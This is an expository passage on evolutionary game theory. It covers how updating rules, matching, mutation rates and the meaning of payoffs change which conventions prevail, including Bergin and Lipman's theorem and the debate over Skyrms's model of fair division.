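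A mixture of strategies can also dominate a strategy that none of them dominates alone. Suppose X pays 3 in one situation and 0 in another, Y pays 0 and 3, and Z pays 1 in both. An even mixture of X and Y averages 1.5 in each situation, so it dominates Z. But if growth rises with the square root of the payoff, the growth rates of X and Y average 0.87 in each situation before subtracting the population average, while Z's is 1. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, proved that dynamics satisfying "convex monotonicity" always remove strategies like Z. This condition roughly means that each extra unit of payoff adds at least as much growth as the one before. If growth rates depend on current payoffs but violate the condition, a dominated strategy survives in some games. The replicator equation only just satisfies it, because each unit adds the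 same amount.

### Cooperation on a grid

In the models so far, anyone could meet anyone. Many social models instead place people on a grid or network, where they play with their neighbours and copy them. The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn P each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns T, and the cooperator earns S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so defecting dominates cooperating, and under the replicator equation any mixed population moves towards universal defection.

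Martin Nowak and Robert May put this game on a square grid in 1992. In each round, everyone adds up their payoffs and then copies the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. Alexander gives three sets of payoffs with very different results:

| T | R | P | S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | everyone soon defects |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | cooperators and defectors coexist, with some small regions switching back and forth |
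| 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 | regions of cooperators and defectors keep invading each other |

To see how the switching works, suppose a lone defector is surrounded by cooperators, everyone has eight neighbours, and the payoffs are those in the middle row. The defector earns 8 × 1.2 = 9.6, more than the 8.8 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so all eight neighbours defect in the next round. In the resulting three-by-three block, the defectors at the corners earn 6.3 and those in the middle of each side earn 4.1. All eight have a cooperating neighbour who earns more, so they return to cooperation. Only the defector in the centre remains, and the cycle repeats. If T is 2.8 instead, the corner defectors earn 14.3, and the block keeps growing.

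These results depend on the copying rule as well as on the grid. Suppose people live around a ring, with two neighbours each and the same middle-row payoffs. Where a long stretch of cooperators meets a long stretch of defectors, the border cooperator earns 1.1 and the border defector earns 1.3. If everyone copies the highest earner nearby, the border cooperator keeps cooperating, because the next cooperator along earns 2.2. The border defector also keeps defecting, so the border never moves.

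Under proportional imitation, the border cooperator sometimes compares payoffs with the defector and switches, while the defector never has a reason to copy the cooperator, so defection spreads along the ring. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) proved in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* that on a large ring, proportional imitation almost certainly leads to universal defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in time proportional to the number of people. Having neighbours therefore doesn't protect cooperation by itself. In this example, cooperation survives only when people copy the best result they can see, rather than comparing themselves with just the defector beside them.

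### Who competes with whom on a network

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) compared updating rules on networks where everyone has k neighbours. In the simplest form of the game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Under "death–birth" updating, a random individual dies and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also interprets this as social learning, in which a random person gives up their strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring more successful neighbours.

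Cooperation is "favoured" if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperation is favoured, assuming weak selection. For the first three rules, the last column uses a general formula from *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023).

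| Updating rule | Large population | 100 people, 4 neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| **Death–birth:** copy one of the neighbours | k | 4.26 |
| **Imitation:** the same, but one's own strategy is also a candidate | k + 2 | 6.56 |
| **Pairwise comparison:** compare oneself with one random neighbour | never | never |
| **Birth–death:** a fit individual reproduces and replaces a random neighbour | never | never |

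If helping costs 1 and brings each neighbour 5, death–birth updating favours cooperation but the other three rules do not, even though the game and the network are the same. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later proved the thresholds for death–birth and imitation updating in large populations. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved that birth–death updating never favours cooperation, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

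Wang and colleagues explain the difference by asking whose payoffs compete. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with an immediate neighbour, who has just received the cooperator's help. For N people, cooperation would be favoured only if

−(N − 1)c − b > 0,

which is impossible when b and c are positive. A larger benefit even makes things worse for the cooperator, because the help strengthens a rival. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) gives the same explanation for birth–death updating, where a neighbour who receives help becomes more likely to replace the helper.

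Under death–birth updating, the competitors are two neighbours of the person who is changing strategy, so they are two steps apart. A cooperator usually doesn't help this rival directly. But copying has produced clusters of cooperators, so the cooperator is more likely than the rival to have helpful neighbours. The condition becomes

(N − 2k)b > k(N − 2)c,

which is close to b/c > k when N is large.

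*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers versions in which fitness affects who dies. If a randomly chosen individual reproduces and its offspring tends to displace the least fit neighbour, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death–birth updating. If the least fit members of the whole population tend to die and a random neighbour fills the gap, cooperation is never favoured. Whether birth or death comes first, cooperation can succeed in these four models only if fitness affects the second step, where the neighbours of one place compete with each other.

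People may fall somewhere between these rules. In the model of Wang and colleagues, each person gives some weight to their own payoff and the rest to those of the neighbours they observe. If people ignore their own payoff, it makes no difference how many neighbours they observe, as long as they observe at least two. In the population of 100 with four neighbours each, if people observe all their neighbours, the required ratio rises from 4.26 when they ignore their own payoff to about 14 when they give it half the weight. If they give it more than about 92 per cent of the weight, no benefit is large enough. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, found a similar threshold when they added the focal individual's own payoff to death–birth updating.

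All these thresholds describe a slight bias. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, argue that assuming weak selection is justified because many things besides the game influence which strategies spread. That is reasonable, but under weak selection, a lone cooperator among 100 people may count as "favoured" when its chance of taking over is only just above 1 per cent. The updating rule's effect also varies between games. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) reports that on grids, death–birth updating promotes cooperation much more than birth–death updating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that the pattern is subtler in the Snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Hawk–Dove.

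### Games with more than two players

In a public goods game, each contributor pays into a common fund, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among everyone in the group. If r is smaller than the number of people in the group, a contributor gets back only part of their own contribution. On a network, each person organises one game with all their neighbours and joins the games their neighbours organise.

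Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the outcome of these games also depends on whether a person's neighbours are neighbours of each other. For 100 people with four neighbours each and no such overlap, their formula predicts that contributing is favoured only when r exceeds 3.77 under death–birth updating and 5.21 under pairwise comparison. Each group has five members, so contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff when r is below 5, and only death–birth updating can favour it in that range.

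They also report that the effect reverses when overlap is low enough, so that contributing spreads more easily if people give more weight to their own payoff. With no overlap, this requires each person to have at least fourteen neighbours in a population of 100. But in these cases their formula also requires r to be larger than the group size, which means each contribution returns more to the contributor than it costs. The reversal therefore doesn't contradict the finding that attention to one's own payoff makes costly cooperation harder.

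Wang, Perc and Szolnoki extended the analysis to any number of strategies, for large populations under weak selection. For pairwise comparison they derived

dxᵢ/dt ∝ xᵢ(πᵢ⁽⁰⁾ − πᵢ⁽¹⁾),

where πᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the average payoff of people using strategy i and πᵢ⁽¹⁾ is the average payoff of their neighbours. Under death–birth updating, the comparison is with people two steps away. The population average of the replicator equation thus gives way to what a strategy's competitors earn, and the updating rule determines who those competitors are.

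Wang, Perc and Szolnoki applied this to the punishment of defectors, the people who don't contribute. In a well-mixed population, costly punishment fails because some people contribute but leave the punishing to others. The researchers calculated how severe punishment must be to change this on a network. Above that level, defectors either disappear or take part in a cycle like Rock–Paper–Scissors.

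### What changes with the rule and what does not

Bomze showed that stable resting points are Nash equilibria, and Szabó and Fáth note that this result extends to a very broad class of dynamics. Results like this, which hold under many updating rules, are most secure when the population is large and well mixed and people respond to average payoffs.

| Result | Where rules agree | What can change it |
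|---|---|---|
| **Which of two strategies gains** | large, well-mixed populations where people move towards the higher average payoff | comparing single results; favouring rare or common strategies |
| **Which resting points can last** | most rules that respond to payoffs | switching without comparing payoffs; frequent errors |
| **Which strategy is likelier to take over a small population** | weak selection | the payoff-to-fitness mapping, when selection is stronger |
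| **Whether a dominated strategy disappears** | payoff-monotone rules, if one other strategy dominates it; best response | trying strategies from a list; meeting several people before choosing |
| **Whether cooperation is favoured on a network** | rules with the same pattern of competition | competing with immediate neighbours instead of people two steps away |

Even with two strategies in a large, well-mixed population, the agreement between updating rules depends on fixed payoffs. Liu, Cao and Wu (2022) show in *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* that if the probability of copying rises with the difference in average payoff, the population follows the same path as under the replicator equation, differing only in speed. They then let behaviour affect the environment, which in turn changes the payoffs. In a shared fishery, for example, restraint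 lets the stock recover, a plentiful stock makes heavy fishing more profitable, and a depleted stock makes restraint more profitable.

The balance point between restraint and heavy fishing is the same for every such copying rule, and so is its stability after a small disturbance, but larger movements can differ. Under the replicator equation, the fishery cannot settle into a moderate-sized repeating cycle that nearby paths approach. When the balance point is unstable, the swings carry the fishery ever closer to the extremes. Under a curved rule such as Fermi, the swings can stop growing, leaving the fishery in a cycle of depletion and recovery that repeats indefinitely.

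## The case that these models can be made to give any result

Modellers usually choose the updating rule, the mapping from payoffs to fitness and the pattern of neighbours themselves, and each of these can change the outcome. Alexander raises the objection that a modeller can get "nearly any result" by adjusting the dynamics and the starting conditions, so a model that reproduces a custom is only one of many that could have done so.

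The modeller might then find evidence for the assumptions, such as records of who bowed in 1800 and why people stopped. Finding such evidence is the work of historians and sociologists, and Alexander asks what the model adds once they have done it. A model may instead explain why a custom lasts, but the records already show that it has lasted.

The charge is strongest as a point about evidence. If a modeller would have kept adjusting the assumptions until the model produced the known custom, the model's success is no evidence that the assumptions are true, because it would have succeeded either way.

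### The free choices

A modeller chooses the game, what its payoffs measure, who meets whom, the updating rule, the kind and amount of noise, how long to run the process, and the starting share of each strategy. If the modeller can choose any game, the charge that these models can be made to give any result is trivially true, because some choice of payoffs will reproduce any known custom. Starting from one plausible game and making small changes is more informative.

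Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use a game that could represent traders who either offer credit or insist on cash:

| | against credit | against cash |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit** | 8 | 0 |
| **Cash** | 4 | 6 |

Everyone does best if all offer credit, but cash is safer. If q is the share of traders using cash, credit earns 8(1 − q) on average and cash earns 4 + 2q. The two are equal when q is 0.4, so a large population that starts above 40 per cent cash ends with everyone using cash, and one that starts below ends with everyone offering credit. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption:

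| Version of the model | Cash takes over if it starts above |
|---|---|
| **Random meetings, people respond to average payoffs** | 40% |
| **Game:** credit earns 3 instead of 0 against cash | 57% |
| **Payoff meaning:** people respond to the square root of the money | 25% |
| **Matching:** half of all meetings are with one's own kind | 60% |
| **Updating rule:** people copy anyone who earned more in a single deal | 50% |

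If 45 per cent of traders use cash at the start, they all end up using cash in the first and third versions and offering credit in the other three. None of the five looks unreasonable, and someone who knew only that a town now uses cash could pick a version to match. (Matching also matters a great deal in Skyrms's model of fair division, the most disputed case.)

### How rare mutations select a custom

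In the early 1990s, noise seemed like it might remove one of these choices, the starting point. A mutation in a social model is a change of strategy that the updating rule doesn't call for, such as a mistake or an experiment. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which mutations keep happening. Young did a similar analysis the same year in *The Evolution of Conventions*. Mutations let the population get from any state to any other, so over a long enough run, the share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began. Both papers examine what happens to those shares as mutations become very rare.

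Suppose 100 traders each deal with all the others in every period, and each uses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. With a small probability ε, a trader mutates and does the opposite. Cash is the better reply for a trader if at least 40 of the other 99 used it. If everyone offers credit, 40 traders must mutate in the same period to switch the population to cash. If everyone uses cash, 61 must mutate in the same period to switch it to credit, because credit is the better reply for everyone only when 39 or fewer use cash.

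The probabilities of these two events are roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶¹. The second is smaller by a factor of about ε²¹, which approaches zero as mutations become rarer. The share of time that the population spends using cash therefore approaches one, even though everyone would earn more with credit. Game theorists call cash the "risk-dominant" strategy because it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to use cash or credit. In games with two strategies and two such conventions, this kind of model selects the risk-dominant one.

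Selection can take extremely long. Even if each trader has a one-in-ten chance of mutating each period, a population of 100 that starts with credit will wait about 3 × 10¹⁴ periods on average before 40 mutate together, or nearly a trillion years if a period is a day. Over any history that people could record, the starting point would still determine the outcome, so the modeller's choice of time horizon matters as much as the choice of noise.

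### Bergin and Lipman's theorem

These calculations assume the same mutation rate in every state of the population. Bergin and Lipman point out that this assumption is hard to defend if mutations are experiments. Traders who all offer credit earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to try anything else. Traders who all use cash earn 6 and might experiment in the hope of earning more.

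Suppose the mutation rate is still ε when at least 40 of the 100 traders use cash, but εᵃ when fewer do. The probability of leaving credit is now roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰ᵃ. If a is above 61/40, or 1.525, this is smaller than the ε⁶¹ for leaving cash, and the population spends nearly all its time offering credit. In larger populations the critical value of a approaches 3/2. At exactly the critical value, multiplying one of the rates by a constant can produce any division of time between the two customs.

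Bergin and Lipman proved a general version of this result. Let the matrix P give the probabilities of moving between states of the population without mutations. A long-run prediction is a probability distribution q over states that this process leaves unchanged, so that q = qP. In the trading game, every division of probability between all-credit and all-cash is such a prediction. Suppose each state i can have its own mutation rate εᵢ. Then for any long-run prediction q, there are mutation rates, all as small as one likes, that bring the long-run shares of time spent in each state as close to q as one likes.

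The theorem holds whatever mutants do, under three conditions:

- the process with mutations approaches the process without them as the rates go to zero
- mutations make every state reachable from every other
- the chances of moving out of a state depend only on the mutation rate in that state.

A simple case shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose there are several customs, and a single mutation is enough to end any of them. Let rᵢ be the share of time the population spends with custom i when all the mutation rates are equal. If εᵢ is the mutation rate under custom i, the average stay there is proportional to 1/εᵢ, so with unequal rates its share of time is proportional to rᵢ/εᵢ. The modeller can give each custom i a share of qᵢ by setting εᵢ = c rᵢ/qᵢ, where c can be as small as one likes. There is no such simple formula when it takes many mutations to end a custom, and Bergin and Lipman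 instead used a fixed-point theorem to show that, as the relative mutation rates vary, the long-run shares cover every possible distribution.

This is the closest thing to a proof of Alexander's charge, and in one respect it is stronger than the table of five versions. Each new result in the table required changing the game, the matching or the way people respond to payoffs. Here the modeller keeps all of those and the population size fixed, and varies only how often people do something unexpected.

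### What the theorem does not allow

Under Bergin and Lipman's result, a modeller can choose only among outcomes that were already possible without mutations. If traders use best replies, no choice of vanishing mutation rates will keep 70 per cent of the population using credit and 30 per cent using cash, or make the population settle on a strictly dominated strategy.

This restriction is weaker if people imitate. When everyone cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no defector to copy, so without mutations universal cooperation can last indefinitely. The theorem then implies that some mutation rates would make universal cooperation the long-run prediction. Those rates would have to be extreme, because a single defector is enough to end cooperation, while many people would have to mutate to restore it.

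The theorem also requires mutation rates that shrink at different speeds. If the rate near all-credit is always a tenth of the rate near all-cash, that factor affects the odds, but the extra 21 mutations matter more once both rates are low enough. Bergin and Lipman acknowledge that the selection of risk-dominant customs is quite robust if the rates differ only by constant factors.

In a group of ten traders, it takes 4 simultaneous mutations to leave all-credit and 7 to leave all-cash.

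| Mutation rate near all-credit | Mutation rate near all-cash | Average wait to leave credit | Average wait to leave cash | Share of time with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 79 periods | 93,000 periods | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 500,000 periods | 93,000 periods | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4.8 billion periods | 850 billion periods | 0.6% |

The second and third rows have the same tenfold difference between the two rates. Credit prevails in the second row, but cash prevails in the third, as it must when both rates are low enough. Real people make mistakes at a definite rate, not one that keeps shrinking, so a constant factor can affect the outcome for them even if it makes no difference in the limit. The waits in the third row are also too long to matter to any group of ten people.

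### Deriving mutation rates from mistakes

Bergin and Lipman concluded that modellers need a theory of why mutations happen. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (Van Damme and Weibull, 2000) offers one for mutations that are mistakes. In its model, people can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, but care is unpleasant, and avoiding mistakes altogether would be infinitely unpleasant.

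Let L be the payoff that a person expects to lose through a mistake, and let δv(ε) be the cost of keeping the probability of a mistake down to ε. The person chooses ε to make εL + δv(ε) as small as possible, which requires

−v′(ε) = L/δ.

The left side is the extra cost of reducing ε slightly further, per unit of δ. Van Damme and Weibull use, for example, the cost function v(ε) = ε − ln ε, which gives ε = δ/(δ + L). When everyone offers credit, a trader who uses cash by mistake loses 8 − 4 = 4. When everyone uses cash, a trader who offers credit by mistake loses 6. If δ is 0.1, the mistake rates are about 2.4 per cent with credit and 1.6 per cent with cash. Leaving cash already took more mutations than leaving credit, and now each of those mutations is also rarer.

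The same is true of every symmetric coordination game with two strategies. Suppose A earns a against A and b against B, while B earns c against A and d against B. A is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d, or equivalently a − c > d − b. This means that a player loses more by making a mistake when everyone else uses A than when everyone else uses B. Any theory in which people make mistakes less often when they would lose more will therefore support the original selection of A in these games, regardless of exactly how much effort it takes to be careful.

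In games between two groups, the result can depend on which group makes mistakes. Suppose that only group two makes them in the earlier example, where group one prefers habit A and group two prefers habit B. Group one abandons A only if at least two thirds of the group-two behaviour it observes is B, but it abandons B if a third is A. It therefore takes fewer mistakes to move from B to A than from A to B, so A prevails in the long run. Group one gets its favourite because it makes no mistakes, regardless of how much it values A.

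Van Damme and Weibull also give an example in which the payoffs themselves make one group careless. If both groups use A, group one earns 5 and group two earns 1. If both use B, each earns 2, and a mismatch earns both nothing. Each person chooses a best reply to a sample of the other group's recent behaviour. With a sample of 21, it takes 7 mistakes by group one or 15 by group two to upset A, and 6 mistakes by group two to upset B. If all mistakes are equally likely, A prevails because it takes more mistakes to upset. But group two loses only 1 by making a mistake under A, while every other mistake loses the person making it at least 2. If each of these larger mistakes is as improbable as three of the small ones together, B prevails, because the easiest way to upset A is now 15 small mistakes, while upsetting B is as improbable as 18.

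To exclude such cases, van Damme and Weibull assume that doubling a loss, for example, can't reduce the mistake rate by an ever larger factor as care takes less effort. They also assume that care takes similar effort across groups. All the mistake rates then shrink at the same speed, so Bergin and Lipman's theorem doesn't apply and Young's results hold. The conditions are mild, but they are assumptions about people, and van Damme and Weibull constructed a cost function for this effort that violates the first condition and leaves no single long-run prediction.

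### Errors that follow losses, and experiments that follow earnings

In *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), the economist Ivar Kolstad argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from the assumption that people look at payoff losses when they decide how careful to be, not from the cost of care.

Logit choice, under which mistakes that bring larger losses are rarer, also selects cash. *Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002) had already used van Damme and Weibull's method to derive similar rules. Under logit choice, when noise is low, the probability of a mistake is close to exp(−L/η), where L is the loss from the mistake and η measures the noise. A mistake loses a trader 6 near all-cash and 4 near all-credit, so the mistake rate near all-cash is the 1.5th power of the rate near all-credit. The rates shrink at different speeds, as Bergin and Lipman's theorem requires,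 but the difference makes cash even safer than it is with equal rates. With 100 traders, ending credit takes 40 mistakes with a loss of 4 each, or 160 in total, while ending cash takes 61 mistakes with a loss of 6 each, or 366 in total.

The result is less secure if people respond to what they earn instead of what they would lose by making a mistake. Suppose mutations are experiments, and their probability is exp(−8/η) when credit prevails and exp(−6/η) when cash does. The first rate is the second raised to the power 8/6, or about 1.33, which is below the critical value of 1.525, so cash still prevails in the long run. Subtracting 3 from every payoff changes nobody's preferences or best replies, but it raises the power to 5/3, and credit prevails instead. If the payoffs are utilities, whose zero is arbitrary, the long-run prediction is arbitrary too. Payoff losses don't have this problem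 because they are differences.

People may also experiment less in a state the more often the population has visited it, as in earlier work by the economist Lawrence Blume that Bergin and Lipman describe. Whichever custom is common early on then becomes harder to displace, and several long-run outcomes are again possible. Whether a model treats departures from custom as mistakes or experiments therefore affects its results, and only observing what people do can settle which is right.

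### Local interaction

The claim that a custom takes many mutations to change assumes that everyone deals with everyone. *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* (Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, 2003) studies games in which people deal only with their neighbours. It proves that for any given pattern of mutation rates, the risk-dominant custom prevails once the population is large enough.

Suppose 100 traders stand in a ring and each deals with two neighbours. A trader with one neighbour who uses cash and one who uses credit earns 8 from credit and 4 + 6 = 10 from cash, and so chooses cash. If two adjacent traders switch to cash, both will keep using it, their outer neighbours will join them, and cash will spread around the whole ring. Credit can't spread this way, because a trader prefers it only if both neighbours use it. It takes at least 50 mutations for credit to avoid being driven out.

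Suppose the mutation rate near all-credit is ε¹⁰, so that one mutation there is as improbable as ten elsewhere. The two mutations needed to end credit are then as improbable as 20 elsewhere, but still far more likely than 50. A modeller could prevent the selection of cash by choosing a more extreme rate, since Bergin and Lipman's theorem holds for any fixed population, but a larger ring would restore it. Local interaction also shortens the wait for a switch to cash, because two neighbours are much more likely to make the same mistake at once than 40 strangers are.

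### How much freedom remains

Blume (2003) states in *How noise matters* that, because modellers leave the source of the noise unexplained, this method can succeed only if its results don't depend too much on what the noise is like. Symmetric games with two strategies largely meet this condition if the chance of an error depends on the payoff lost by making it. The condition is harder to meet when there are more customs. Norman notes in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that when mutation rates aren't uniform, the most probable route from one custom to another can change. This affects both which custom is selected in the long run and the waiting time.

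The modeler must also choose the updating rule and how players are matched. Van Damme and Weibull cite a 1996 model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which mutations are rare but the population settles on the custom with the highest payoff, even when it is not risk-dominant. In the trading game, that custom would be credit. A theory of mistakes alone therefore can't justify the prediction that cash will prevail.

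Some results do hold when the mutation rates change. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, add a small, steady flow of mutants to the replicator equation for several populations. They identify resting points that a population can approach under weak mutation, however the modeller divides the mutants among strategies. In their model, every evolutionarily stable state is one of these points. But this kind of mutation never moves a population from one custom to another, so it would leave both credit and cash stable if each trader belonged to one of two groups.

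Once the game is fixed, the charge that these models can be made to give literally any result is too strong. All five versions of the trading game have the same two stable customs, and vanishing mutation rates can't add a third when people use best replies. Modellers can still change which of the two prevails, which is the question rare mutations were supposed to answer. Only weak assumptions are needed to claim that either custom will last once established, but the claim that traders will end up using cash requires evidence about who deals with whom, how people choose, what makes them err or experiment, and whether the change could happen in the time available.

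## The dispute over the evolution of fair division

Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued over whether an evolutionary model can explain why people share equally. The answer depends on modeling choices like those in the trading game, above all on who meets whom.

In divide-the-cake, a simple form of a bargaining game that John Nash devised in 1950, two people with equal claims each demand a share without consulting the other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Any two demands that exactly use up the cake form a Nash equilibrium, so rationality alone doesn't favour 50–50 over 90–10. But demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy among the fixed demands. In a population where everyone asks for half, anyone who asks for more gets nothing and anyone who asks for less gets a smaller share.

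Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), asked how often a population would reach that state. In the version with ten slices, each person always demands the same number, from 0 to 10, and the shares of the eleven strategies follow the replicator equation. Alexander reports that Skyrms found equal division evolving from about 62 per cent of random starting points. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, later ran the model 100,000 times:

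| Demands that remain | Share of starting points |
|---|---|
| **5 only** | 62.2% |
| **4 and 6** | 27.5% |
| **3 and 7** | 8.8% |
| **2 and 8** | 1.5% |
| **1 and 9** | 0.04% |

With the cake cut into more or fewer slices, the first figure stayed between 57 and 63 per cent. It is the size of a basin of attraction, and is a probability only if every starting mixture is equally likely.

### Why unequal mixtures last

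The most common failure can occur with only the demands 4, 5 and 6. Suppose two thirds of the population demand 4 and one third demand 6. People who demand 4 always get it. People who demand 6 get it only when they meet someone who demands 4, so they average 6 × 2/3 = 4. A newcomer who demands 5 also succeeds only against people who demand 4, and so averages 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3. The fair demand therefore can't spread, although everyone would get 5 if they all made it.

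Rare experiments could eventually move the population out of this state. A demand of 5 has to succeed in 80 per cent of meetings to average 4, so another 2/15 of the population would have to switch from 6 to 5. Alexander and Skyrms put this at 1,334 people in a population of 10,000, all experimenting at once. Young had proved that equal division prevails in the long run as experiments become rare, but Alexander and Skyrms doubt the value of an explanation that takes so long to apply.

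Skyrms relied instead on correlation. Let c be the probability that a person is matched with their own kind, with a random partner the rest of the time. Correlation hurts the 6s, who get nothing from each other, so their share falls until their chance of meeting a 4 is back to two thirds. A rare 5 has that same chance of meeting a 4, and also meets another 5 with probability c. It therefore earns

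5(2/3 + c) = 10/3 + 5c,

while the population still averages 4. The fair demand can invade once c exceeds 2/15, or about 0.13. By the same calculation, the 3–7 mixture gives way at about 0.17, the 2–8 mixture at 0.15 and the 1–9 mixture at 0.09. This fits Skyrms's simulations, in which equal division was almost certain to evolve once the correlation reached 0.2.

Fitness has had several meanings in this model. In the version that Skyrms's critics describe, the amount of cake a person gets determines how many offspring they have. Alexander and Skyrms treat the payoffs as money and the equation as a description of imitation. Skyrms (2007) says the dynamics need not be genetic and may represent cultural evolution or social learning.

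The result doesn't require any one of these readings, though the numbers change. If fitness is some other increasing function v of the slices, with v(0) = 0, the 4–6 mixture gives way when c exceeds v(4)/v(5) − v(4)/v(6). The table compares this with a rule under which people copy anyone who got more in a single meeting:

| What makes a demand spread | Share of 4s without correlation | Correlation needed |
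|---|---|---|
| **Offspring or copying in proportion to slices** | 67% | 0.13 |
| **The same, but in proportion to the square root of slices** | 82% | 0.08 |
| **The same, but in proportion to the square of slices** | 44% | 0.20 |
| **Copying anyone who got more in one meeting** | 50% | 0.09 |

The third figure is just under 0.2, so a correlation of 0.2 is enough in every row, and also for the other three unequal mixtures under each of these rules. Skyrms's conclusion is therefore fairly robust to what fitness means, provided that people tend to meet their own kind.

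### Would greedy people seek each other out?

D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, challenged that assumption. Skyrms had suggested that individuals tend to meet others who make the same demand because members of a population don't disperse far. This makes sense if relatives live close together and share genes for their demands, but D'Arms and colleagues point out that Skyrms gave no evidence for such genes. Relying on such genes would also mean giving up the claim that the explanation works equally well for culture.

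Teaching and imitation could also produce some correlation, since people who grow up together learn the same habits and deal with one another. But D'Arms and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that people choose strategies and partners for what they expect to gain. In their version, people can demand a third (modest), a half (fair) or two thirds (greedy). Fair people gain by meeting each other and avoiding the greedy. Greedy people get nothing from each other, so they should look for modest partners. Modest people get their third from any partner, so they needn't care whom they meet.

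A calculation for a very large population shows how much this matters. Take a mixture of modest and greedy people in which both average a third of the cake, and add a few fair people:

| Tendency to meet one's own kind | Greedy share of the mixture | Average for a rare fair person |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 0.25 |
| **0.2 for everyone** | 37.5% | 0.35 |
| **0.2 for fair people only** | 50% | 0.30 |
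| **0.2 for fair people, −0.2 for greedy people** | 62.5% | 0.25 |

The value of −0.2 means that a greedy person is a fifth less likely than chance to meet another greedy person. Fair people can invade only in the second row, where they average more than a third. Correlation helps them there partly because it makes greedy people meet each other more often, and they get nothing when they do. In the last row, greedy people avoid each other, which cancels the benefit that fair people get from clustering.

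D'Arms and colleagues simulated finite populations and found the same pattern. With a correlation of 0.2 for everyone, the mixture of greedy and modest people virtually disappeared. It returned when only fair people correlated. When greedy people also avoided each other, the mixture's basin of attraction was about 67 per cent larger than when only fair people correlated. Deducting the effort of searching from both groups' payoffs enlarged it by about another 13 per cent. These rough estimates compare basin sizes and are not probabilities of an unequal outcome.

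The criticism is strong because the motive it proposes for choosing partners is at least as plausible as Skyrms's assumption. It doesn't show that people would end up dividing unequally, since universal fairness remains stable in all these versions. The population could also leave the mixture if fair people found each other more reliably. In the large-population calculation, fair people would need a correlation above a third if greedy people met at random, and above about 0.47 if greedy people avoided each other at the rate in the table.

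The critics' simulation also treats partner choice and the spread of strategies inconsistently. The critics justify the pairing by appeal to rational deliberation, but in the simulation anyone who gets no cake dies, and the survivors multiply according to their shares. People who deliberate would change their demands instead of dying. The critics' objection doesn't depend on deaths, because the large-population calculation holds for births or copying in proportion to average shares. But a model in which people also deliberate about their demands would need a different updating rule.

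Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, suspected that self-interested choice of partners would have a similar effect. They also added a strategy that is equally likely to demand one third or two thirds. If everyone uses it, they average a third each, while a newcomer who makes the fair demand of half averages only a quarter. This strategy is therefore stable too, without any division into modest and greedy people. Enough positive correlation would still help the fair demand, but they left open which of the two stable strategies would evolve more often.

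### Why this game?

Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, asks whether our ancestors ever faced anything like divide-the-cake. In some versions, a referee takes the cake if the demands are too high. Kitcher asks why the claimants would obey the referee, and why a referee strong enough to enforce the rule wouldn't take everything. In most quarrels over a fruit tree or a safe territory, one animal would also have been stronger or faster than the other, so their claims would not have been equal.

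D'Arms and colleagues suggest that the game can do without the referee, because two people who have obtained food together might argue until it spoils, or fight and lose more than it is worth. Such situations are more common than ones with a referee, but the people in them usually know each other, which again raises the question of how they choose partners. Wagner notes that standard bargaining models also simplify by treating the resource as a windfall and leaving out how anyone produced it. If one person did most of the work, an equal split may not seem fair.

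Kitcher sketched a different game, based on the social lives of chimpanzees and bonobos. Suppose N animals each visit k food sources, and there are fewer than Nk sources. The strongest animals would take most of the food, but two weaker ones can drive off a stronger one if their combined strength is greater. They must then divide what they win, while the animal they displaced looks for an ally. Larger alliances then form, with smaller ones inside them. Kitcher doubted that anyone could solve such a game precisely, and gave no figures for how often it would lead to equal division.

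In his sketch, animals also watch how others bargain and decide whether to accept them as allies, so the food an animal gets today only partly determines its reproductive success. A weak animal that accepts small shares may be chosen as a partner more often. It would do better with 3 slices from each of ten joint efforts (30 in total) than with 5 slices from each of four (20 in total). Interpreting the payoffs as offspring therefore doesn't justify using slices of cake as the numbers in the matrix. Kitcher adds that Skyrms's equation may not apply if genes and cultural habits are spreading at the same time.

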